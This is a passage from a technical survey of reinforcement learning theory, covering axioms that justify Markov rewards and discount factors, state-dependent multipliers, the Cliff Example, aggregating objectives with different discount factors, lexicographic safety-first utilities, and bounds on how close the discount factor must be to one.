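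An example from Abel and colleagues violates both axioms. A designer wants an agent to take different actions in two states, but does not mind which action it takes in which state. The better action in the second state therefore depends on which action the agent took in the first. No value of γ(x) can reverse the order of two futures, so a reward for the latest step can represent this goal only if the state also records the earlier action.

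*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from the theorem that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. The theorem covers only finite histories. For policies that run for ever, Bowling and colleagues rely on their rule of comparing the first n steps. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that this rule lets a preference change back and forth for a long time before it settles.

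### Multipliers above one

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a similar formula without an upper limit on the multiplier. Pitis starts from preferences over prospects, where a prospect is a state paired with the policy the agent follows from that state onwards. Pitis avoids comparing histories directly because a history does not show how the agent would have behaved in a dangerous place that it risked entering but happened to miss. Comparing policies alone would not work either, because which of two policies is better can depend on the agent's current state.

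The first four of the seven axioms are a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for strict preference. Independence and continuity are almost unchanged, while asymmetry and negative transitivity replace completeness and transitivity. Asymmetry means that if an agent prefers A to B, it does not prefer B to A. Negative transitivity means that if an agent prefers neither A to B nor B to C, it does not prefer A to C.

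The other three concern planning:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: if two policies lead to exactly the same process from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- Dynamic consistency: before taking an action, the agent ranks policies for the time after it as it will rank them once it has acted but does not yet know the result.
- Horizon continuity: the utility of following one policy for n steps and another from then on approaches the utility of following the first policy for ever as n grows.

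Pitis also assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on time or earlier history. If they do depend on the history, one can add the relevant part of it to the state.

Dynamic consistency takes the place of memorylessness in the proof. For a fixed state s and action a, it makes two utility functions over later policies rank them alike, so one is again a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If the agent takes action a and then follows policy P, the result is

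U(s, a then P) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a)·E[U(s′, P)],

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the expected value. The proof makes no use of horizon continuity, and it requires only that the multiplier Γ(s, a) be positive.

This derivation applies the independence axiom to the agent's own random choices as well as to chance in the environment. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derives rewards and discounts from expected utility and dynamic consistency, but applies independence only to chance in the environment, which allows an agent to value some randomness in its own actions.

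Horizon continuity restricts the multipliers only in the long run. Events after n steps affect present utility through a product of n multipliers, averaged over the routes the agent may take. This average effect must shrink to zero as n grows, but individual multipliers can exceed 1.

The supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a walker who tries to stay on a path but slips off half the time. With simpler numbers, suppose each attempt earns 1 and has a multiplier of 1.5, and everything after a slip is worth 0. The walker's expected utility U satisfies U = 1 + 1.5·½·U, so U = 4. On average, each step on the path multiplies the weight of the future by 0.75. A walker who never slipped would collect 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + …, which grows without limit, but the probability of never slipping is zero. If the walker could not slip, a multiplier of 1.5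 would violate horizon continuity.

*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a comparable condition from economics. In work by Stachurski and Zhang, the discount factor depends on the state and has to be below one only on average in the long run.

### The Meyer–Epstein argument

R. F. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (1983) had already derived the same kind of formula and concluded that no multiplier can exceed 1. Epstein considers infinite consumption streams in which the amount in each period lies between zero and a fixed maximum. A continuous utility function on these streams must be bounded.

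Suppose that consuming some amount c had a multiplier m(c) above 1. Putting n periods of c in front of two streams, one better than the other, would then multiply the difference between their utilities by m(c)ⁿ. Even with a multiplier of 1.01, the difference would be more than a thousand times as large after 695 periods. It would grow without limit as n increased, which is impossible if utility is bounded.

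Epstein can also rule out a multiplier of exactly 1. If the multiplier were 1, the utility of a constant stream of c would equal r(c) plus itself, so r(c) would be 0 and putting c in front of any stream would leave its utility unchanged. But putting enough periods of c in front of any stream brings it arbitrarily close to the constant stream. By continuity, all streams would be equally good, which contradicts Epstein's assumption that at least one is better than another.

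Every multiplier is therefore below 1, and an agent facing a fair coin always prefers to delay the worse of two streams. Tjalling Koopmans's earlier theory had no lotteries, and he could establish impatience only for some streams. Epstein takes this difference as support for the view that uncertainty contributes to discounting.

Pitis has two replies. First, the prospect framework requires only that a state and policy together have a finite utility, so the sum of discounted rewards along a single history need not converge, as with the walker's endless path. Second, even if every history had to have a bounded utility, the argument assumes that the agent can repeat any step indefinitely. A chess program does not need preferences about playing the pawn move e4 over and over, because the rules make that impossible.

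Pitis's replies are sound for a fixed environment, but they do not help a designer whose preferences should apply in every environment. Suppose that waiting for one step gives no reward and has a multiplier of 1.01, and that the agent can collect a prize worth 100 whenever it likes. Waiting once makes the prize worth 101 and waiting twice makes it worth 102.01, so there is no best time to collect it. This problem arises only if the environment lets the agent keep waiting. Bowling and colleagues define preferences without reference to an environment, so they have a good reason to limit γ(x) to at most 1, but the limit is an assumption in their theorem. They could not derive it from Epstein's argument, since they do not require utilities to be bounded.

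### Koopmans's stationarity

All these conditions descend from the stationarity axiom in Koopmans (1960), *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*. Koopmans compared infinite programmes of consumption without uncertainty. In the version of the axiom in Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier must not change which programme the person prefers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such preferences as depending on relative delays, not calendar dates.

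Stationarity is memorylessness without lotteries, and it implies less. Preferences between outcomes that are certain fix a utility function only up to an increasing transformation, which may stretch some differences more than others. From stationarity alone, it follows only that the utility of c followed by a programme y is an increasing function of the utility of y, and this function may differ for each c. Once the person also ranks lotteries, each function must be a straight line with the multiplier m(c) as its slope.

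To get a single discount factor, Bleichrodt and colleagues use a second axiom from Koopmans, initial-tradeoff independence. When two programmes differ only in their first two periods, the choice between them must not depend on what follows. The traveller's preferences violate this axiom because the multipliers differ. The bus is better than the train if nothing follows (2 against 1), but worse if both lead to the museum (4 against 11). Together with some technical conditions, the two axioms imply that the person maximises a sum of utilities for each period, discounted by one constant factor between 0 and 1.

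Epstein proves a similar result for lotteries. If preferences between lotteries over the first two periods do not depend on later consumption, every multiplier is the same. Epstein also shows that requiring this for the first period alone is not enough, because the multipliers could still vary, with each equal to a fixed constant plus a fixed multiple of that period's reward.

Koopmans's original axioms unintentionally require the utility of a single period to be bounded. If it were not, some programme could offer a utility of 1/γᵗ in each period t. Each period would then add 1 to the discounted total, making it infinite, yet the axioms require a preference between all programmes. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting which programmes a person has to compare. A programme qualifies if some constant programme is exactly as good and if its distant future does not matter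 too much. The second condition means that if the person prefers the programme to a constant one, they must still prefer it when the constant consumption replaces everything after a sufficiently late period, and likewise if they like it less. In Pitis's chess example, the trouble also comes from requiring preferences about sequences that need not be considered.

People might satisfy stationarity only approximately. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) examines one form of approximation, for preferences about dated payments. Someone might, for example, want a slightly different premium for waiting a week depending on whether the week starts today or next month. The paper measures the relative difference between the two amounts and converts it into an equally good payment at the later date. If these equivalent payments stay within a fixed limit for all delays, and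 the discount factor for a delay t decreases towards zero as t grows, then the discount factor must equal γᵗ exactly. Even small departures would break the limit, because the conversion magnifies them increasingly as the delay grows.

### One multiplier for every step

The usual reinforcement learning objective uses the same γ at every step. For temporal γ-indifference, this means the same γ must make the agent indifferent between the two gambles for every step x, whereas Bowling and colleagues allow a different γ for each step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses this stricter requirement as its fifth axiom, Fixed Discount Indifference. The fixed γ must be above 0 and may equal 1.

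One can state the same requirement without mentioning a discount factor. Suppose that preferences are memoryless, that any history can follow any step, and that a fair coin decides between two steps, x and y. Future A follows one of them and future B the other. The agent must be indifferent to which future follows which step. The expected utility of pairing x with A and y with B exceeds that of the opposite pairing by

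½[m(x) − m(y)]·[u(A) − u(B)].

Unless the agent is indifferent between all futures, this is zero for all futures exactly when m(x) = m(y). The traveller fails the test because pairing the bus with the museum and the train with the beach gives an expected utility of 6.5, while the opposite pairing gives 7.3. If both journeys had a multiplier of 0.9, both pairings would give 9.6.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention a stronger version of this condition, which they trace to Meyer, in which x and y can be sequences of steps, possibly of different lengths. Allowing different lengths rules out discounting. With a constant discount factor, one step has a multiplier of γ and two steps have γ², and these are equal only if γ is 1 (or 0, which memorylessness excludes). This version, together with memorylessness, can therefore replace additivity.

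Requiring an agent's plans to stay consistent over time (dynamic consistency) gives no reason to prefer a constant γ to multipliers that vary between steps. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* recounts Robert Strotz's classic result that time-varying discount rates can make people abandon their plans even when they have learned nothing new. But a multiplier that depends on the step itself does not have this effect. It stays the same whether the step is a year away or happens next, so the agent's ranking of the remaining plans does not change as the step comes closer.

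Even ordinary tasks that end do not quite have a constant discount factor in this framework. Bowling and colleagues note that the discount is zero on termination and a positive constant elsewhere. A designer can restore a single γ by adding a final state that repeats forever with zero reward, as Pitis does to fit such tasks into an endless process. This remedy is not enough for all preferences. Every objective with bounded rewards and a fixed γ below 1 satisfies all seven of Pitis's axioms, but so does the Cliff Example in the same paper, which no fixed γ can represent with its existing states.

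## Preferences that no fixed discount factor represents

### Three paths along a cliff

In the Cliff Example, Pitis imagines an agent that walks along the side of a cliff for ever. There are three parallel paths. At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down to the next one, but it can never climb back up. Staying on the low path for ever has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. Four other walks have these utilities:

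| Walk | Utility |
| --- | --- |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, stay for one step, then jump down | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, stay for one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Nothing about these numbers looks irrational. The low path is the best place to be, and it is better to get there sooner.

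Now suppose that the agent gets a fixed reward for each kind of step and that γ = 0.9. An endless walk on the low path is worth ten times its reward per step, so that reward must be 10. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth the reward for the jump plus 0.9 × 100. The total has to be 80, so the jump earns −10. The remaining rewards follow in the same way:

- staying on the middle path: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
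- jumping from the high path to the middle one: 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2
- staying on the high path: 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3

An endless walk on the middle path is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and an endless walk on the high path is worth −30. Their utilities were 0 and 50 respectively, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed.

No other discount factor below one does better. For a general γ, staying on the middle path earns 70 − 80γ per step and staying on the high path earns 60 − 70γ. The difference is 10(1 − γ) per step, so the endless middle walk is always worth exactly 10 more. Moving γ closer to one only lowers both values, from 60 and 50 at γ = 0.5 to −920 and −930 at γ = 0.99.

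With a fixed γ, the utility lost in the first step of delay determines the total loss from an endless delay. On both upper paths, the first step of delay lowers utility by 10. With a fixed γ, the next step must lower it by 10γ and the one after by 10γ², for a total loss of 10/(1 − γ) on either path. But the agent's utilities imply losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on for the high path, 20 in total, and losses of 10, 8.75, 7.66 and so on for the middle path, 80 in total.

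Multipliers that depend on the step, as in the formula u(x·h) = r(x) + m(x)·u(h), can represent both patterns. Pitis gives these:

| Step | Reward | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay on the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from high to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
| Stay on the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

The seven utilities determine the rows for staying on the two upper paths but only partly determine the others. One could also keep γ = 0.9 and let the reward depend on the steps the agent has already taken. Since no multiplier exceeds 0.9, differences between utilities shrink fast enough for such a reward to be bounded.

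### A reward that is right only for the best policy

No fixed γ gives the right values for all the walks in the Cliff Example, but the rewards of 10, −10, −2, −2 and −3 still make the agent jump down at once, which is the best policy. Pitis proves that such rewards always exist for preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and have an optimal policy. For any γ in [0, 1), exactly one reward function gives every state and action its true utility when behaviour afterwards is optimal. Pitis calls the resulting decision process the "optimizing MDP".

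To construct it, let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, and let U*(s′) be the utility of acting optimally from the next state. The reward is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ·E[U*(s′)].

If the agent does act optimally afterwards, the discounted future is worth γ·E[U*(s′)], which cancels the subtracted term and leaves U*(s, a). The agent therefore values each action correctly and picks the best one. As with the gardening robot whose reference policy was optimal, the designer must already have solved the task to compute these rewards.

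An agent that follows the optimizing MDP's rewards can choose badly if it has not found the optimal policy. Suppose the walker starts on the high path and has not discovered that it can jump from the middle path to the low one. It compares staying on the high path, which has a utility of 50, with jumping once and staying on the middle path, which has a utility of −2 + 0.9 × 0 = −2. At γ = 0.9, the optimizing MDP assigns a value of −30 to staying and −20 to jumping, so the agent jumps and loses 52 units of utility.

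Pitis derives a formula for the gap between value and utility, which is easiest to read as a sum over mistakes. An action's loss is how far U*(s, a) falls below the utility of the best action in that state. The shortfall in a policy's value is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by γ once for every step before it. The shortfall in its utility is the same sum with the true multipliers of those steps in place of γ. On either upper path, each step of staying has a loss of 10. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall in value is 100 on both paths, but the shortfall in utility is 20 on the high path and 80 on the middle one.

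An agent whose every action is nearly optimal loses little utility, provided that the true multipliers do not add up to too much. If γ is at least as large as every multiplier, a policy's value is never higher than its utility, so a policy with high value also has high utility. In the Cliff Example, any γ from 0.9 upwards gives this guarantee, although it gets weaker as γ rises. The guarantee cannot be used to tell which of two poor policies is worse, and it fails if some multiplier exceeds one.

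Pitis doubts that general-purpose agents will ever reach the optimum. Humans don't, and human goals may be too complex for any agent to pursue perfectly. One remedy is to give the agent the multipliers along with the rewards, as Martha White proposed in 2017 for practical reasons. But the multipliers are hard to specify because small errors have large effects. For example, raising a multiplier from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless constant reward by 11 per cent. Pitis also suggests having the agent first choose a goal and then use a reward designed for that goal alone.

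### Two owners, one robot

A fixed discount factor can also fail when each of several objectives has one. Suppose a household robot serves an impatient owner with a discount factor of 0.9 and a patient owner with a factor of 0.99. It adds up their discounted returns with equal weight. If a reward matters equally to both, the robot's effective discount factor between one step and the next is the ratio of the combined weights:

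| Steps from now | Weight for the impatient owner | Weight for the patient owner | Effective factor for the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.965 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.818 | 0.978 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.605 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.990 |

The effective factor drifts towards 0.99 because the impatient owner hardly cares about distant rewards. If the robot goes back to equal weights at every step, it will change its plans. Suppose it can do one of two jobs at step 20, worth 3 to the impatient owner or 1 to the patient one. At the start, the jobs' discounted values are 0.36 and 0.82, so it plans to do the patient owner's job. It keeps that plan with 12 steps to go but switches to the impatient owner's job with 11 to go, although nobody has learned anything new.

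Repeated reversals can leave an agent with the worst outcome available. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example called the Procrastinator's Peril, in which an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 3, and playing once and then working for ever is worth 3.2, which is the best plan. So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it ends up playing for ever, which is worth 1.

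A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a single discount factor, cannot produce the best plan here. The environment has only one state, so if playing is the only optimal action now, it is always the only optimal action. To play once and then stop, the agent must remember that it has played.

Pitis proves a general version of this. The argument begins with a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the robot and both owners maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the robot is indifferent whenever both owners are, then the robot's utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of the impatient and the patient owner, and take two plans for the time after the next step. Suppose that, once that step is over, the plans differ by D₁ in value for the impatient owner and by D₂ for the patient one. To the robot, the difference is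 then w₁D₁ + w₂D₂. Before the step it is 0.9w₁D₁ + 0.99w₂D₂. A robot with a consistent ranking and a discount factor γ needs

0.9w₁D₁ + 0.99w₂D₂ = γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

γ has to be 0.9 for plans that differ only for the impatient owner and 0.99 for plans that differ only for the patient owner. A single γ can meet both requirements only if one of the weights is zero, which would mean ignoring that owner.

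Letting the weights change solves this problem. After every step, the robot multiplies each owner's weight by that owner's discount factor. By step 20 the weights are 0.12 and 0.82, and the robot still prefers the patient owner's job, as it did at the start. But the reward for a job now depends on when the robot does it. If the discount factors are constant, the robot only needs to keep track of the time. If they depend on states and actions, it has to remember one number per objective, which is far less than its whole history.

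Pitis leaves the robot's overall discount factor open and considers the choice normative. The choice doesn't affect how plans are ranked from the start, because the changing weights compensate for it, but it greatly affects the size of the rewards. With an overall factor of 0.99, the robot multiplies the impatient owner's rewards by (10/11)ᵗ, which shrinks over time. With 0.9, it multiplies the patient owner's rewards by 1.1ᵗ, which grows without limit. The highest individual factor is therefore the natural choice for a learning agent, so a single very patient owner is enough to push the overall factor close to one.

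The owners may not want the robot to be fully consistent. By step 100, the impatient owner's weight is 0.00007 of the patient owner's, so the robot all but ignores a person who still lives in the house. More generally, the preferences at the first step determine everything that follows. Pitis objects that people should not be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors, and proposes "historical discounting", in which the new weight after each step is a mixture of the consistently updated weight and the original one. If the updated weight makes up 98 per cent of the mixture, the impatient owner's relative weight settles at about 0.18. The robot is then slightly inconsistent, but both owners keep some influence.

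### Orderings of policies

The preferences so far have come from utilities for walks or from sums of discounted returns. Abel and colleagues let the designer specify a task more freely, as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories of a fixed length. They prove that, for each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One such task is the goal, mentioned earlier, of taking different actions in two states. For example, a robot that alternates between two rooms no matter what it does might have to vacuum one room and mop the other. If the robot does a in room 1 and b in room 2, its return is

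[r(1, a) + γr(2, b)]/(1 − γ²).

The sum of the two acceptable policies' returns contains each of the four rewards once, and so does the sum for the two unacceptable policies. The two sums are therefore equal whatever γ is, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones. Some orderings of two-step histories can't be represented for the same reason, because the histories' returns give the same sums. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can't be expressed even if the designer chooses γ along with the reward. Another of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

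A task is easier to express with a reward if the acceptable policies need not be equally good. If only mopping both rooms is unacceptable, any reward that makes the other three policies optimal also makes mopping both rooms optimal. But a reward of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping gives all three a higher return than mopping both rooms.

How common are inexpressible tasks? Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. (*The syntax and semantics of goals* restates the theorem as though every finite environment had an inexpressible set. That is too strong: with one state and two actions, a reward can express any set.)

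A designer can find out whether a suitable reward exists. For a fixed policy and γ, the return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the agent earns it. The requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can solve many such inequalities together. For sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues only need to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single action. But the designer has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

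Bowling and colleagues object to defining a goal by policies. They take intelligence to be the computational part of achieving goals. If the goal is already a list of acceptable policies, the agent only has to compute how to carry out one of them. They also point out that some of the counterexamples concern things that can never happen. In one, the designer accepts a policy but rejects another that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same histories, and Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal must then rank them equally.

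The objection is fair for the unreachable state but not for the two rooms, because a designer can state the two-room goal in terms of what happens, without mentioning policies. That goal conflicts with the fifth axiom, so the designer has to change either the goal or the form of the reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward machine, which can remember what the robot did in the last room, can express a preference of this kind. So can linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "eventually reach this state". But when neither the environment nor the policies involve chance, linear temporal logic can only sort policies into two groups, so it can't rank three policies from best to worst.

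Another option is to use several rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such rewards can characterise every set of deterministic policies apart from degenerate cases. In the two rooms, the designer could use one reward for vacuuming and another for mopping, and accept a policy only if its return from each is above zero. According to Bowling and colleagues, gaining this expressive power always means violating at least one of their axioms.

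### Safety first

Continuity is the axiom people have the most obvious reason to give up. It requires them to accept some small enough risk of disaster for even a minor improvement. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study an agent that rejects continuity. Under their Safety First axiom, a lottery with any chance of disaster is worse than every lottery with none.

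Suppose an agent prefers a good safe outcome to a mediocre safe one, prefers both to a disaster, and would take the mediocre outcome over any gamble that risks disaster. Continuity requires some gamble between the good outcome and the disaster to be exactly as good as the mediocre outcome. But for this agent the gamble is worse if it has any chance of disaster and better if it has none, so no probability makes the agent indifferent.

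Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that an agent whose preferences satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except continuity still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares lists as a dictionary orders words, so a later number matters only if all earlier ones are equal. Hausner's theorem does not specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if there is one kind of disaster and continuity holds among safe lotteries. A safe outcome has the utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and a disaster has (−1, 0). The expected value of the first number is the negative of the probability of disaster.

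For example, an agent driving a delivery van can take a road with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident and an expected reward of 10, or a road with a two-in-a-million chance and an expected reward of 1,000. The agent takes the safer road. An ordinary reward produces the same choice if the penalty for an accident is above 990 million. If the risks differed by one in a billion, the penalty would have to be above 990 billion, and no finite penalty is large enough for every possible difference in risk. As Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge, a single reward may well be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change.

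They also add memorylessness, with an exception for events that end the task. Suppose a step x is followed by a history h. If h is safe and has the ordinary utility v(h), the utility of the whole is (0, r(x) + γ(x)v(h)), as in the previous theory. If h contains a disaster, the utility is (−1, 0), so the disaster cancels all the reward the agent earned before it. A disaster is also equally bad whenever it happens, because the multiplier for safety is exactly one, even if the multiplier for reward is much lower.

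Designers more often handle safety with a constraint, such as a maximum probability of an accident. An agent with a constraint may have to choose at random to stay just within the limit, and its best policy can depend on where it starts. This is because constraints can violate independence as well as continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that an agent with dictionary-ordered utilities avoids both problems, since some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. They also compare the approaches on a task where the shortest path to a target crosses an unsafe area. An agent with a limited penalty, or a constraint that tolerates some risk, may cut through the area to save time, whereas an agent that puts safety first goes around it.

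Strict priority is rarely what people want for ordinary risks. Almost everything an agent does changes the probability of an accident a little, so two actions are rarely equally safe and the reward would hardly ever affect the choice. An agent that has to estimate these probabilities may give up a large reward because of a tiny error in its estimates. Some algorithms therefore allow some slack in the first objective, which brings back the trade-off that strict priority was supposed to exclude.

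The proof that a deterministic policy is optimal from every state does not cover Safety First, because the proof requires every multiplier to be below one and Safety First sets the multiplier for safety to exactly one. A designer could meet the requirement by discounting disasters slightly, but the agent would then have a reason to postpone a disaster instead of preventing it. With a multiplier of 0.999 for safety, the agent prefers a 1.05 per cent chance of a disaster in 100 steps to a 1 per cent chance of one now, because the later risk counts as only 0.95 per cent. With a multiplier of 0.9999, the later risk counts as 1.04 per cent, and the agent correctly chooses the smaller risk.

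## Utility that depends on a final outcome: how close to one the discount factor must be

Many goals concern only how an episode ends: whether the rover brought back its sample, or whether an answer was correct. The simplest reward for such a goal is the utility U of the outcome, which the designer pays once, at the step T when the episode ends. The return is then γ^T·U, so the agent maximises

E[γ^T·U] instead of E[U].

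A designer could remove the difference by multiplying the reward by γ^(−T), or by setting γ to 1. Many designers do neither, and how much they lose depends on how much T varies between policies.

### Speed against reliability

Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. A fast plan succeeds with probability p₁ after t steps, and a slow plan succeeds with a higher probability p₂ after t + d steps. The agent chooses the slow plan if γ^(t+d)·p₂ is greater than γ^t·p₁. Dividing both sides by γ^t·p₂ gives γ^d > p₁/p₂, or

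γ > (p₁/p₂)^(1/d).

The starting time t cancels, so only the extra delay and the ratio of the two probabilities matter. If the fast plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the slow one succeeds 95 per cent of the time but takes 100 extra steps, the threshold for γ is 0.99946. At γ = 0.999, the slow plan's discounted chance is 0.95 × 0.905 = 0.860, compared with 0.90 for the fast plan, so the agent picks the worse plan. At γ = 0.9995, the slow plan's discounted chance is 0.904, so the agent picks the better one.

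At γ = 0.999 the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, which is ten times the delay but still too short for the agent to choose the slow plan. The agent will choose that plan only if it would not give up 5 percentage points of success to avoid the delay, which requires an effective horizon of about 1,850 steps. The table gives the threshold for other cases in which the slow plan succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

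| Fast plan succeeds | 10 extra steps | 100 extra steps | 1,000 extra steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.938 | 0.9936 | 0.99936 |
| 90% | 0.9946 | 0.99946 | 0.999946 |
| 94% | 0.9989 | 0.99989 | 0.999989 |

The same formula works for outcomes of any positive value if expected utilities replace the probabilities. It also covers some tasks that never end. In an example from *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019), an agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk for H steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. It stays if ε exceeds γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, the agent stays for any γ below 0.9954, even though the other place gives 100 times as much reward per step. Denis argues that the word "myopic", usually reserved for a discount factor of zero, fits every factor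 below the threshold.

### How much utility discounting can cost

A designer often doesn't know which plans the agent will have to compare. There is still a guarantee if U is never negative and every episode ends by step H. Let B be a policy with the highest expected utility, and D a policy with the highest expected discounted return. Then

E_D[U] ≥ E_D[γ^T·U] ≥ E_B[γ^T·U] ≥ γ^H·E_B[U],

where the subscript names the policy that the agent follows. The first inequality holds because discounting cannot increase a utility that is zero or more. The next holds because D maximises the discounted return, and the last because T is at most H. So the agent keeps at least a share γ^H of the best expected utility.

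To keep a share k, it is enough that γ is at least k^(1/H):

| Longest episode | γ that keeps 90% | γ that keeps 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 0.9895 | 0.9990 |
| 100 steps | 0.99895 | 0.99990 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.999895 | 0.999990 |

As a rule of thumb, guaranteeing 99 per cent of the best achievable expected utility requires an effective horizon about a hundred times as long as the longest episode. A designer who knows nothing else about the task cannot guarantee this with a shorter horizon. If one plan gives utility slightly above γ^H immediately and another gives 1 at step H, the agent chooses the first and gets only slightly more than a fraction γ^H of the best available utility.

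Knowing the length of the shortest episode improves the guarantee, because only differences in length matter. If every episode lasts between 900 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed share is γ^100, so a discount factor of 0.9999 is enough to guarantee 99 per cent. The argument also holds if the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies, with B as the best policy in that set. If training stops when the discounted return is still δ below its maximum, the agent loses at most a further δ of utility.

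Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) prove the bounds behind this guarantee in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, for games in which each agent has a goal such as reaching a target before the episode ends without ever colliding. An agent receives 1 at the end if it has met its goal and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its probability of success. The discounted return lies between γ^H times that probability and the probability itself. A factor of at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) therefore keeps the return within ξ of the probability of success for every combination of strategies. They add that a designer who wants to maximise the probability of success exactly can set γ to 1.

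### Where to put zero

The guarantee requires U to be zero or more. This is a restriction under discounting because adding a constant to U can change preferences, although it never does in standard expected utility theory.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between an outcome with utility 1 after 100 steps and one with utility 0.5 now. The later outcome has a discounted value of 0.37, so the agent takes the earlier one. If the designer subtracts 1 from both utilities, the choice is between 0 after 100 steps and −0.5 now, and the agent waits.

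Adding a constant c to U changes the expected return by c·E[γ^T]. This term is largest in magnitude for policies that finish early, so a positive c rewards finishing early and a negative c rewards finishing late, whatever the outcome. In the example, subtracting about 0.21 from U is enough to reverse the choice.

The constant can also make the agent too slow. The table compares three plans at γ = 0.99 under two common ways of rewarding success and failure.

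| Plan | Chance of success | Return if success is 1 and failure 0 | Return if success is 0 and failure −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 90% now | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| Slow and careful | 95% after 100 steps | 0.348 | −0.018 |
| Slow and careless | 85% after 100 steps | 0.311 | −0.055 |

The careful plan is the best and the careless plan is the worst. An agent that receives 1 for success chooses the quick plan. An agent that receives −1 for failure chooses the careful plan, but it also ranks the careless plan above the quick one. If the careful plan became unavailable, it would spend 100 steps on the careless plan, which fails more often than the quick one.

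The second agent makes this mistake because discounting shrinks distant losses as well as distant gains, so postponing a loss raises the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, a certain loss of 1 at step 200 counts as a loss of 0.134, while an immediate 20 per cent chance of losing 1 counts as a loss of 0.2. The agent therefore chooses the certain loss, although its expected loss is five times as large. It chooses correctly only when γ^200 exceeds 0.2, which requires γ above about 0.992. A factor of 0.999 corrects this choice, but the agent would still prefer a certain loss at step 200 to an 85 per cent chance of the same loss now.

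When every utility is zero or negative, the same reasoning as for gains shows that the agent's expected loss is at most γ^(−H) times the smallest achievable expected loss. This factor is 7.5 for γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 200 steps. An agent that can avoid all loss with certainty will do so at any γ above zero, because even a postponed loss is worse than none. Discounting is dangerous in tasks where some risk is unavoidable and the agent can choose between a small risk soon and a large one later.

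The guarantee is strongest when the worst possible outcome has a utility of 0. If its utility is negative, the agent may postpone outcomes with negative utility. If its utility is positive, the guaranteed share includes the constant added to every utility. For example, if utilities run from 100 to 101, the agent can keep 99 per cent of the best expected utility and still lose the entire difference between the best outcome and the worst.

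### When a factor below one is exactly right

If all episodes have the same length H, the ranking of policies is the same at any γ above zero, because every return is γ^H·U and discounting multiplies all expected utilities by the same positive number. Adding a constant to U doesn't change the ranking either, because it adds the same amount to every return. Adalat and colleagues note that exact Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone) also stay the same, although what an agent can gain by deviating from other combinations is multiplied by γ^H.

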